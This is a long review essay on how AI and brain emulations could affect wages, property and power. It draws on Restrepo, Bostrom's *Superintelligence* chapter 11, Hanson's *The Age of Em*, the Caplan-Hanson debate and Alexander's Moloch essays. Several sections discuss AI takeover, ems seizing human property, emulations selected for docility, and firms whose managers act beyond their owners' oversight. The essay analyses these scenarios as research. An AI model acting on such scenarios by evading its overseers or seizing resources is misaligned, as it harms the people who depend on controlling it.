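Some economists doubted that machines would lower average pay. In *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), Caselli and Manning complained that such warnings rested largely on verbal argument, which is unfair to Hanson and to Sachs and Kotlikoff. In their own models, average wages rise as long as investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods and the new technology does not weaken competition. In the version published in 2019, they added that technology is unlikely to cut pay for every kind of worker at once.

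The reasoning is that if people can build as much capital as they want, labour is the only thing that stays scarce, so workers gain. This does not refute the earlier models, because they do not meet that condition. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, capital cannot expand because the young can no longer afford to save. In Hanson's model, something besides labour is scarce. The adjustment could also be slow. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) found that real wages in their main model fall at first and can take generations to recover.

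Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if it must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, and "supplementary" if it need not, such as live performance. In his model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it is not worth the computing power.

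People still earn something, because a person who does a job frees the computers that would otherwise do it. If the computers needed to replicate a nurse's work could produce $80,000 a year elsewhere, she earns $80,000, and she still earns that when the economy is a thousand times larger. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54. A human brain may perform 10^16 to 10^18. If capacity reached 10^54, all human brains together would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total, and labour's share of income would be practically zero.

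Wages keep falling in Hanson's model but level off in Restrepo's, mainly because the models differ in how much an extra machine adds to output. In Hanson's model, each extra machine worker adds less than the last, so human labour of the same kind is worth less too. In Restrepo's model, computers can supply everything that production needs, so extra computing power keeps its value, and so does the human work that replaces it.

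Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up below their level before AI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as they did before, using the old methods. If their work were worth less than that in the AI economy, moving them would be profitable, and an efficient market would already have done it. The argument applies to workers as a group, so particular workers can still end up earning less than before. Total wages can also drop suddenly from a peak during the transition if machines learn a valuable skill before the rest of the economy has adjusted.

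The zone would have to outbid the AI economy for the fields and power stations it needs. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if these are scarce, though he expects AI to make more land and energy available. The reservation that Korinek and Stiglitz describe is in effect the same zone with its land secured by law. Without that security, Restrepo makes only the weaker claim that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. He reasons that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but many people own no land.

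Other recent models also distinguish wages from labour's share of income. Mookherjee and Ray, who began their project in 2017, point out that a person can keep accumulating shares but cannot make copies of herself. Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero, although real wages could rise indefinitely. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall only if AI can replace labour much more easily than existing estimates suggest. Those estimates come from an economy in which machines could not yet do most jobs, so they provide little evidence about one in which machines can do them all. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), which considers the transition to such an economy, labour income can either collapse or stay above zero. The outcome depends largely on whether the tasks that need people disappear faster than AI makes people more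 productive at the remaining ones.

So wages need not fall to subsistence, even if machines can do everything. Labour's share of income is much harder to maintain, and as it shrinks, a person's position depends increasingly on what she already owned. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and that 42% held no stocks in 2022. About half of what the poorer half of Americans own is real estate, typically their own home. Hanson had recommended real estate in 1994 as one way to prepare. Trammell thinks an ordinary house would be a poor investment in an automated economy, because it contributes nothing to making robots or computers and the very rich won't want to live in it.

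## The multipolar chapter of Superintelligence

The multipolar chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combines Hanson's economics with Bostrom's own earlier argument about evolution. It also discusses theft, revolt and the welfare of the machines, which economists mostly left out of their equations.

Chapter 11 fills 26 of the book's roughly 260 pages. Most of the other chapters deal with how a machine might become far more intelligent than people, why it might take over, and how its makers might control it. Bostrom also considered a world of many powers because some people hoped that a powerful machine would act acceptably if it had to coexist with many others like it, and because such a world might come about without anyone choosing it.

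Reviewers tended to follow the book's emphasis. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) is mostly about takeover and control, but it mentions Hanson's doubt that one project could ever improve its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world. If Hanson is right, chapter 11 may be the most useful part of the book. Katja Grace, a researcher who led a weekly online reading group on the book, warned in *Superintelligence 17* that the chapter's small share of the pages probably did not reflect wider agreement that a singleton was more likely or more important.

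### Horses, wages and capital

Bostrom began with a world in which digital minds are cheap and arrive fairly quickly, governments regulate them lightly, and property rights are secure. He chose this world because it is the easiest to analyze with standard economics, and did not present it as the most likely or the best.

In the chapter's multipolar scenario, wages fall to about what a machine substitute costs, except where customers insist on a human. Concert-goers might want a musician who feels the music, though engineers might build a machine that feels it too. Some groups might refuse machine-made goods on principle, as many Muslims and Jews refuse certain foods.

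Bostrom compared workers to the horses that tractors and cars replaced. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of them for slaughter because no other work would cover the cost of keeping them. The number has since risen to just under 10 million because more Americans can afford to ride for pleasure.

The economist Wassily Leontief had made the same comparison between workers and horses in the early 1980s, and it is now mostly scorned. As *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts, unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 peak, and median real wages have not fallen as he feared. But in 1910, after decades of radical technological progress, horses were still indispensable on farms, on roads and in war. Forty good years for human workers are therefore weak evidence about what will happen once machines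 can do everything people do.

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes, expects smart machines always to complement people. A doctor who already works partly as a friend, coach and persuader would keep her job, and people who grew rich by working with machines would hire many others as, in effect, personal servants. Bostrom similarly thought that new trillionaires might pay extra for "fair-trade" human labour. He and Cowen differ mainly over how many people could live on such work. For comparison, after machines replaced most working horses, demand for riding restored the horse population to less than two-fifths of its 1915 level.

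Unlike horses, people own capital. Bostrom put capital's share of world income at about 30%, with workers receiving the rest, and Trammell gives a range of 20% to 40% for rich countries. If AI counts as capital and does all the work, capital's share rises to nearly 100%. If total income also grew a hundredfold, owners of capital would receive about 330 times as much as before, so even modest savings could become a fortune.

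Many people have no savings. In Denmark and Sweden, 30% of the population reported negative wealth, often young middle-class people with student loans or credit card debt. A pension would help if the scheme held investments, but many European schemes pay today's pensioners out of today's wages, and that money would disappear along with the wages.

Unlike horses, people can also vote for redistribution. Bostrom calculated that paying all seven billion people then alive $90,000 a year would cost $630 trillion, ten times world output at the time. But output had grown about nineteenfold over the twentieth century. Two more centuries of such growth would multiply it by about 360, and the payments would then take about 3% of it. An intelligence explosion might produce that growth much sooner.

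He went further and suggested that a single country could support everyone on Earth for the share of income that many countries now spend on foreign aid. That would take much more growth. If supporting everyone cost 3% of world output, a country producing a quarter of that output would have to give away 12% of its income, and very few countries give even 1% in aid.

### The common pool

The pension calculation assumes a constant population, which is roughly reasonable for humans over a few decades but not for software. Bostrom therefore considered clans with different habits. Some spend everything and become poor. Others multiply until each member has barely enough to live on. The most prudent multiply more slowly than their wealth grows, so they become richer per head.

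Two of these clans could be families of copies of Ada and Ben, the uploaded lawyers from Hanson's scenario. Each family starts with 100 copies and an investment income of $10 million a year, and each copy costs $1,000 a year to run. Ada's family stays at 100, while Ben's keeps copying for as long as a new copy can survive. If each family supports only its own members, Ben's grows to 10,000 copies with $1,000 each, while Ada's copies still have $100,000 each. If a government instead pools the $20 million and divides it equally among all the copies, Ben's family grows to 19,900, and all 20,000 copies, including Ada's, end up with $1,000 each.

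The pool ruins Ada because every new copy of Ben has a claim on her income. Her restraint only leaves room for more copies of him. The outcome changes if offspring receive their resources from "their parents' purses", as Grace put it in her summary.

This protects Ada's family but leaves in poverty 10,000 copies of Ben who did not choose to be made. A stricter law could require parents to give each copy a decent endowment. If that meant an income of $20,000 a year, Ben's family would have to stop at 500. But someone would have to enforce the law, and Hanson's debate with Hughes had already shown how hard it might be to find copies running on a hidden computer.

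One popular way of helping people without savings has the same problem. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18, with a temporary ban on selling it. This could work well for young Danes, but if uploads also qualified, the scheme would be another common pool, because each new copy would be entitled to a portfolio.

Uploads that can copy themselves complicate voting as much as they complicate money. A member of the reading group observed that many people want everyone to have the vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and the rich to be unable to buy elections. A rich upload could in effect buy an election by paying for more copies of itself, each with a vote.

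In the following week's discussion, *Superintelligence 18*, another member proposed treating an original and all its copies as one "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income. Ben's family would then gain nothing from the state by growing. But copies diverge over time, and some will want to leave. Letting them leave freely and claim their own income would allow families to draw more from the state by copying again, while preventing them from leaving might give the family the power of life and death over them. The proposer suggested an annual quota of departures based on economic growth. A critic replied that less productive families would still need protection from harder-working ones, and that any system becomes feasible once a single power can enforce whatever law it likes.

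### How long the owners stay rich

Ada's investments protect her only if they keep up with everyone else's. Bostrom suspected that humans would earn lower returns than machines, because an investor who is both rich and skilled can beat the market. Machines would then come to own almost the whole economy, although human wealth could still grow in absolute terms.

Bostrom made one exception, for the case where someone had completely solved the control problem. A human could then have a machine manage her savings at no cost and with no conflict of interest, and she would earn whatever machines earn. This is one of the few places in the chapter where he considered what full control would be worth to an ordinary owner. Full control would raise her return, but a family that saved more than hers would still overtake her, and in the long run he expected the economy to belong to "misers who own half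 the city and live under a bridge".

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, is more pessimistic and doubts that humans would stay secure by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they began by owning all the capital and the rule of law survived. Beren compares them to the landed aristocracy, who owned nearly all the capital before the Industrial Revolution, controlled politics and lived on rents. Bostrom's exception partly answers this. A duke with a brilliant and perfectly loyal steward might have sold his fields in time and bought railways, but the steward could not have stopped manufacturers from also growing rich and demanding seats in Parliament.

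Property also has to stay secure for long enough. By a calculation Bostrom credited to Shulman, if the digital world runs a thousand times faster than ours, a person who hopes to live another 50 years needs the digital political order to hold for 50,000 years of its own time. No human state has come close to that stability. Even if the risk of a war or similar cataclysm were only 0.01% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would be 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%.

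If humans lost much of their property, or multiplied until there was too little for everyone, most of them might become what Bostrom called idle rentiers, living poorly on savings or a small state pension. Anti-ageing medicine, virtual reality and pleasure drugs would exist, but they could not afford them. They might take drugs to stunt their growth and slow their metabolism so that they needed less food. At the extreme, people might be reduced to barely conscious brains in vats, saving up to have a robot make a clone of them.

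Their idleness would be sensible because, in Bostrom's example, an hour of work pays one cent but uses up an extra two cents' worth of food. They might even keep some political influence by giving AI agents power of attorney to vote for them.

Grace thought all this possible but not especially likely. In *Superintelligence 18* she wrote that biological humans would do quite well if they had some capital, did not lose too much of it to theft or clever manoeuvring, and did not multiply too much. These risks did not seem very large to her. She is probably right about population growth for the next few generations. Theft is harder to dismiss if the digital world moves as fast as Shulman supposed. The requirement to have some capital also leaves out anyone in debt, unless somebody gives them a share before the machines arrive.

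### Workers who live for a day

Most of the people in this economy might be digital, so Bostrom thought their welfare could matter more than that of the human owners. He doubted it would make much difference whether they were slaves or free. A free worker on a subsistence wage would spend all of it on hardware and electricity, which a slave's owner would pay for directly. If a law raised wages, investors could copy workers who would happily hand the extra money back.

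In 1994 Hanson thought ownership mattered a great deal, because slaves revolt. Bostrom could set aside the risk of revolt because he assumed that owners in his scenario could reliably choose their workers' motives. The possible victims in this part of the chapter are the machines that humans have succeeded in controlling.

In the reading group's discussion, Hanson called the idea of workers donating their wages fanciful, since people on near-subsistence pay have little to donate. He said owners would only need workers willing to create copies that earn low wages. He also objected to the comparison with slavery. He wrote that most people who have ever lived were poor, but that a typical poor person did not live like a slave. Poor emulations would work long hours, yet they need not feel hunger, cold or sickness, and their surroundings could look luxurious. Someone replied that competition would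 favour emulations who ignored the scenery and thought only about work. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not be too distracting, but saw no reason they could not also be luxurious.

This answers the worry about physical hardship, about which Bostrom largely shared Hanson's optimism. It does less to answer the worry about choice, because a worker whom investors selected for compliance may never want to leave, even if free to do so.

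Many of these workers might live very briefly. A trained shop assistant may need to remember a customer for only twenty minutes. An employer could train one emulation for years, give it a holiday and a good night's sleep, play it a rousing speech, and then save its state. Each morning the employer would start as many copies as it needed that day, and erase them in the evening. The copies would not mind this much, because employers would have selected emulations that didn't.

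Whether the workers would enjoy their days depends on which mood made them most productive, since owners could adjust mood as they liked. Bostrom did not predict misery. He thought joyful eagerness might prove best for most jobs, in which case the era could be close to paradise, but so might an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Surveys find that most people today are fairly happy, but he suggested that cheerfulness may have evolved partly because it impressed our ancestors' neighbours. If so, it might lose its use, like Ada's wit, once others can inspect a mind directly. He wanted someone to keep the power to step in if things went badly, and workers to have a way to end lives that had become worse than death.

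In the longer run, Bostrom wrote, machines might have no moods at all. He repeated his 2004 scenario of minds that outsource their thinking piece by piece, and added that pleasure and pain may be a worse way to motivate a machine than an explicit statement of its goals. The result could be what he called a "Disneyland with no children", a society of economic and technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

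Bostrom admitted that it would be hard to recognise. We do not know what kinds of machine would emerge, or what a machine needs to be conscious. His earlier remedy, a tax on outsourcing to subsidise minds capable of enjoyment, would require a government to know which minds those were.

### A second leap

Bostrom thought that a world of many powers might not last. Emulations, for example, would probably spend much of their time on AI research, and might design minds far better than their own. Whoever built such minds first might gain a large enough lead to take control.

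A very small lead might be enough. If research runs a thousand times faster than it does today, a project three days ahead has a lead equal to about eight years of progress at today's pace. But if spies and copied files also spread discoveries a thousand times faster, a three-day lead is no more useful than it is now.

### Loyalty in place of control

A singleton could also grow out of what Shulman called superorganisms in 2010, which are families of self-sacrificing copies. Shulman expected them to have large economic advantages, but Bostrom was more interested in what they could do for a government.

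A ruler today has to watch, pay and punish officials because they have their own goals. Shulman's ruler would instead choose one trustworthy emulation and test it exhaustively, with staged temptations and direct inspection of its software, then save it and make billions of copies to staff the army, the police and the civil service. Because experience would gradually change each copy, it would agree to be deleted after working briefly and replaced by a fresh one. The ruler would not need to threaten these officials, since they would share the group's goals and be replaced before that changed.

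There could be as many of these officials as other residents. Shulman noted that a government could use them to ban weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal constitution, or make a tyranny permanent. Their loyalty would prevent disobedience, but everyone else would depend on whoever chose the original.

Few people would accept deletion so easily, but Shulman thought that enough of them might already exist. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He acknowledged that accepting replacement by a sibling copy is a further step, but argued that even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to take it. If Ada makes two copies and cares about both equally, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

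Bostrom described a superorganism as needing a partial solution to the control problem, because copying a mind does not ensure that the copies share a goal. A copy of a selfish man has the same character but a different goal, since it cares about itself and not about him. The makers of a superorganism must therefore be able to give many minds the same goal, but they need not be able to choose any goal they like.

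Shulman (2010) applied his argument to intelligent software in general, not only to copied people, in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk he gave in Oxford that January. Designed minds might suit the scheme better if their makers could build in devotion to the group from the start.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied in part that workers who do different jobs learn different things, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned back into one mind. A family that keeps restarting from a single template would have to use whichever copy was best on average, and rivals could beat it at each particular task. Hanson added that evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teamwork, so pushing them further might make them somewhat less mentally agile. He concluded that organisations would become somewhat larger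 at most.

Bostrom's version partly answers this, because a family could train one branch as accountants and another as engineers. Each branch would still have to stop learning or risk becoming disloyal. That could be a severe handicap for a software company but may matter much less to a police force, so Shulman's argument seems stronger for governments than for firms.

### Peace by treaty

Rival powers might instead agree to unite, which would let them avoid wars, slow down dangerous research and, if they also limited copying, guarantee everyone a standard of living. Bostrom asked why states so often fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them, and whether advanced machines would do any better.

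States often hold back from treaties because they expect the others to cheat. A reliable lie detector would help, but a president could order her staff to break the treaty and hide it from her, then have her memory of the order erased. She would then pass the test honestly. Shulman proposed inspection teams made up of copies from every member's ruling family. Each inspector could alert the world independently, all messages would be short and public, and the team would regularly be reset to its saved state so that it could not take secrets home.

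The parties must also agree on how to divide the gains. An AI negotiator might be able to commit verifiably to never accepting less than 99%. The others would then have to choose between 1% and nothing, unless they had already committed to refusing unfair offers, so whoever commits first has the advantage. Bostrom hoped that a shared sense of fairness would settle the division, but did not claim to know that it would.

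Some treaties also need an enforcer stronger than any of the signatories, which would in effect be a singleton. The signatories could design it together only if they knew how to build a machine whose motives they could all trust, so a treaty of this kind depends on a solution to the control problem. Bostrom closed the chapter by warning that a world of many powers might only obscure that problem by adding new ones, and returned to how to keep a single superintelligent machine safe.

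Bostrom's first whole book about a world in which AI turns out well was *Deep Utopia* (2024), published ten years after *Superintelligence*. By then he was less concerned with who would own the machines than with what would be left for people to do. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, he is not sure that even raising children would remain a human task, because the machines might be better at it.

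## The Age of Em and its retired humans

Bostrom expected human owners to do well as long as their property stayed secure. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) forecast a world where emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work, and hopes for ordinary humans depend on the same condition. His 1994 essay had explained how copying, lending and selection would push wages down. The book also describes the rest of the society, including its cooling pipes and religions. Only about 2% of the book is about biological humans, by the estimate of Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University.

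### One assumption and many details

Hanson assumed that engineers can copy a brain cheaply but do not understand it well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks. He then applied what specialists already agree on to ems, topic by topic, from city planning to friendship. He used the most likely answer when one seemed to stand out clearly, and tended to use the one that was easiest to analyse when several seemed about equally likely. That is partly why the markets he describes are competitive and lightly regulated, though he also expected places that regulated ems heavily to lose out to places that did not.

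Hanson put the chance of the exact scenario in *The Age of Em* at much less than one in a thousand. In a passage quoted in Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% whether or not they do. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, these figures imply roughly a one in three chance that they hold.

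Sandberg, who wrote the 2008 study of brain emulation with Bostrom, thought the book would become a classic but that Hanson had done too little to show that emulation was plausible. He also repeated the standard warning that each detail added to a scenario makes it more convincing and less likely to come true. He suggested looking for the smallest changes to the assumptions that would transform the outcome. For ordinary humans, one such change would be to assume that their property is not safe.

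### The forecast in numbers

In the book, copies of about 1,000 people earn most of the wages, although in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016) Hanson spoke of "the best few hundred humans". All the copies of one person form a clan. Once firms have scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful ways to tweak their minds, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. A typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a human, so it lives through almost three years in one of our days. In *Variations*, a late chapter, Hanson allowed for a factor of four either way.

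In Hanson's scenario, the economy doubles about once a month, compared with once every 15 years today. He gave two reasons for this estimate. First, some 3D printers could already print about half of their own parts in three days, and if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. Second, growth sped up greatly with farming and again with industry, and another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. The em era lasts a year or two before something else replaces it, but a typical em experiences that as one or two thousand years. Two years of monthly doublings would make the economy about 17 million times as large.

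Caplan called this growth rate Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He argued that zoning rules alone might prevent it, as might shortages of natural resources or suitable land. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have said the same before farming and before industry. Caplan's argument is stronger. The printer figures show how fast a machine could copy itself given enough metal, electricity and space, but the bottlenecks he described concern those supplies. Two past jumps in growth are also weak evidence for the size of a third.

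The dispute matters to retired humans because their income depends on economic growth. A woman with $100,000 invested in an economy that doubles every month would have $6.4 million after six months, if her investments kept pace. If they grew at 6% a year instead, she would have about $103,000. She could lose her job in either case, though whatever held back growth might also limit the number of ems and so slow the fall in wages.

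### Rich, but far from the cities

People remain better at plenty of tasks when the machines are very unlike them. But Hanson told Klein that because ems are so similar to people, if they are much better than people at any job, they are probably better at almost all jobs.

In most of the economists' models, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. In Hanson's book it rises, because his machines, the ems, are workers who earn wages. Humans receive none of those wages directly, but ems spend much of their pay on hardware, energy and cooling. Much of that money goes to the owners of computers and power stations, who are at first human.

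Humans' share of total wealth then falls, even as they grow richer. If humans owned everything at the start and their wealth grew 1,000-fold in a year while the economy grew 4,096-fold, they would own about 24% by the end. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, attributes the decline to the ems' greater cunning and suggests that the human economy might become so small by comparison that ems would not bother to buy it up.

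Ems crowd into a few very dense cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the space and may carry near-boiling water. Humans live elsewhere and have little influence over these cities. Hanson thought that giving every em one vote would work badly, but weighting votes by mental speed seemed feasible to him. If the same rule applied to humans, a typical em would have a thousand times as many votes as a human. He expected ems to be grateful to humans but not to respect them.

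Caplan objected to Hanson's description of these humans as "marginalized". He wrote that we would not call foragers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets but ran none of its companies. Hanson replied that he had chosen such words to acknowledge people who minded no longer being at the centre of the action, even though humans could own most of the em world for a while. Caplan (2016) thought this worry silly, since nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars. But shareholders may control less than the comparison implies. When a reader of Caplan's first review suggested that humans would control the ems from the beginning, Hanson told him to consider how much control stockholders have over public firms today. They would have much less over a firm run by ems. If they met once a year to elect directors, the managers would experience a thousand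 years between meetings. The firm might still pay good dividends, but its owners could not follow what it was doing, and their objections to its decisions would come far too late.

Owning shares in such a firm is still far better than owning nothing. Hanson states that humans are "collectively" rich, but any particular human may not be. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said that those without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans". Ems who wanted to help might mainly offer people the chance to become ems. Becoming an em would seldom lead to a good job, because the top thousand clans hold most of the jobs.

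Hanson advised making sure, before any ems exist, that everyone has assets or insurance to cover their needs, since the change could take as little as five years once it begins. A government that waited would struggle to catch up. If a parliament took three months to pass a pension law, the economy would grow eightfold and a typical em would experience 250 years. The pension would be easier to afford by then, but anyone in the em cities who wanted to avoid paying for it would have had all that time to prepare.

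### Why ems might leave human property alone

In two 2009 blog posts about robots in general, Hanson gave his main reason for expecting machines to respect human property. Most of the students he had asked wanted weak, stupid, short-lived robots that would stay below them in status, while most of a group of experts at a workshop wanted robots with the right values. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson argued against both preferences by comparing robots to immigrants. He held that a country does best with capable, law-abiding immigrants and need not care much about what else they want. He also warned that immigrants with votes might overturn the laws under which the natives prosper, and that very unhappy ones might revolt.

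The next day, Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* extended his 1994 argument about why short people do not rise up against tall ones. He argued that organising the robbery of a small group, such as pensioners, takes effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Each success also makes the next robbery easier to organise, so everyone who joins in has more to fear. Victims who live and trade among everyone else hear about the plan early and can retaliate or suggest a different target.

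In the book, Hanson applied this reasoning to ems, who also retire. After perhaps a century of work, an em's mind becomes too inflexible to compete, and it may then live more slowly and cheaply on its savings. If working ems could seize the property of idle humans, they would have reason to fear for their own retirement.

The fear of setting a precedent protects humans less the more they own, so it protects them least at the start of the em era, when they own almost everything. If humans own 1% of all wealth, taking it would make ems about 1% richer. An em that cares only about its expected wealth should refuse to take part if the precedent adds even a 2% chance that it will later lose everything. If humans own 90%, taking it would make ems ten times as rich, and the same em should take part unless the added chance of ruin is above 90%. More cautious ems would be harder to tempt, and Hanson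 expected selection to favour investors who never stake all they have.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* examines the argument in more detail and finds two supports for law that do not depend on human kindness. Anyone plotting to rob a minority must recruit a majority without being reported, and the people they approach will worry about the precedent. Both supports weaken when an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else, because plotters can then guess without asking who will side with them, and can expect the looting to stop at the line. The post recommends having many kinds of robot, including human-robot mixtures, and avoiding separate laws for each group.

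Living among the majority does not always protect an easily identified minority. Uganda's Asian residents ran much of the country's commerce, and many of their families had lived there for generations. In 1972 Idi Amin gave most of them 90 days to leave, and his government handed their shops and factories to other people.

The line between humans and ems would be even clearer. Hanson's hope for humans depends on shared institutions and many direct social ties. But his ems live in cities unsuited to humans, and most would think so fast that talking with a human would be excruciatingly slow. Retired ems might help link the two groups, because they too live slowly and depend on investments. But although an attack on everyone who lives off investments would hurt retired ems, a law that applied only to biological humans would not.

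Even if people's property is safe, an AI's values still matter. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* points out that a person would gain far more from a world economy whose main goal was to please her than from one that only traded with her.

### Would the ems be docile?

Caplan and Hanson had once almost agreed about this. After a conversation in May 2011, Caplan (2011) summed up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who argued that a growing population makes people richer. In this view, robots would multiply until they earned only enough to subsist, while humans would live much better because they owned land, capital and the robots. One reader replied that the future looked worse for the many humans who owned none of these.

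By 2016 Caplan thought that the future Hanson described would end in disaster. Many generations of ems would live and work in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, he calculated, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That requires about a hundred generations per human year, or a new one every ten years of a typical em's time. With 30-year generations, the risk is about 15% in one human year and 28% in two. The 0.5% is a guess, and nobody knows whether the danger would grow with the ems' time or with ours.

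Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the em era. He and Caplan debated in public at the Soho Forum on 17 October 2016. Caplan reported in *Against Robotic Panic* that Hanson had admitted a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented under the post that he had meant to say at most 30%.

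Caplan did not expect this, because he thought employers would copy people who would never rebel. Caplan (2016) set out his reasoning in July 2016. Most people would have little sympathy for ems, so the law would not protect them. Humans would choose whose brains to copy and the conditions the copies woke up in. Employers normally have a selfish reason not to rely on threats, because they cannot tell how much a worker can produce and so end up punishing people who are already doing their best. With ems, they could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and demand the same of all the others. Employers would keep selecting for docility, as farmers do with animals, so there would be little danger of an organised revolt.

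Humans would then be "fabulously rich and safe", in Caplan's words. He considered this a great outcome because he doubted that ems would be conscious. If ems are conscious, most of the minds in this world would be slaves working under threat of pain.

Hanson did not rule out slavery, but he saw little profit in owning a worker whose wage would barely cover its upkeep. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he also pointed out that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so people would volunteer only if they expected others to treat their copies well. Scanning anyone else would mean killing them against their will. He added that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. Caplan's main counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly while working in fear of execution.

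At Hanson's request, Caplan checked the claims on five random pages of *The Age of Em* and judged 80% of them wrong. Hanson counted Caplan's verdicts again in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and got 63%, or 31% when he left out those that assumed ems would be robot-like. Much of their disagreement is therefore about which people employers would copy.

Neither man had evidence about workers whom an employer can copy, test and erase. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey raised a problem that remains even if Caplan is right about the ems' docility. An owner who checks on the firm once a day leaves ordinary em workers alone for three or four years of their own time, and the fastest managers for roughly millennia. McCluskey expected such a firm to lose to one that gave its managers more discretion. Competition would push owners to stop giving orders even if their managers were perfectly willing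 to obey.

### If emulation does not come first

Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human level, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) said the book's most uncertain assumptions were those about how hard human-level intelligence is to understand.

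Hanson had briefly considered faster progress in AI software as a variation on his main scenario, but he did not soon change his mind about the order of events. In his 2017 TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he still said that software as smart as people might take centuries at past rates of progress, and he doubted that grand new theories of intelligence would bring it much sooner. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he also repeated the forecast of monthly doubling and thousandfold speed.

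Contrary to the book's forecast, as of 2026 trained AI systems write software and do other skilled work for hours at a time, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Engineers built these systems by training large networks on huge amounts of data, without a grand theory of intelligence, and still only partly understand how the systems work. Emulation may yet arrive, but ems would then have to compete with trained AI, and the book relies on a long period without such competition.

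Sandberg thought the economic argument would hold whether the workers were ems or designed AI, because in both cases investors can turn capital almost directly into labour. The clans, marriages and religions make sense only for copied people. It is less clear whether the argument about property applies only to ems. Hanson's 2009 posts were about robots of any kind, but in the book he also relied on traits that ems inherit from humans or share with them, such as friendships and the prospect of retirement. A trained AI would have no retirement to save for unless somebody gave it one. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts would give them some of the stake in the law that Hanson expected ems to have.

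Most AI companies are trying to build something closer to Caplan's docile servants than to Hanson's free workers. If they succeed, humans have less to fear from the machines and more from their owners, so it matters a great deal how many owners there are. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* notes that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover more easily than millions could. A few companies that each ran millions of obedient copies of one system might be in that position. They would not need to recruit a majority in secret, and their machines would not worry about who might be targeted next.

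## Alexander's essays on competition and an economy without people

Many of the losses described so far come about when one competitor gains an advantage by giving up something people care about, such as leisure or a human workforce, and the others must then give it up too or lose. In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that this trap also explains arms races, the spread of farming and much else, and that technology will make it harder to escape. In 2016 he wrote that it might lead to an economy that keeps growing but no longer needs people.

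### What holds the traps back

Alexander used the name Moloch for competitions that reward people for sacrificing something they value. He borrowed it from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and it originally belonged to an ancient god to whom, by tradition, parents sacrificed their children in exchange for victory in war. People who make the sacrifice pull ahead at first, but once all the remaining competitors have made it, nobody has an advantage and the thing they valued is gone. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts fourteen scenarios in the essay. The idea was not entirely new. A commenter on Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014) pointed out that the economist Robert Frank had already written about "positional arms races".

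In one of Alexander's examples, a few rats land on an island full of food. They live well and have time to make art. Their descendants multiply until the island holds 10,000 rats, and after that some of each generation die of hunger. Rats who give up art and spend the time looking for food die slightly less often. After enough generations no rat makes art, and the rats are as hungry as they were just before they gave it up.

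Another example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out their own profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone uses one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. They soon copy him, and profits return to zero. Unlike the rats who cared about art, who are gone, the fish farmers are all still there and could try to reach an agreement.

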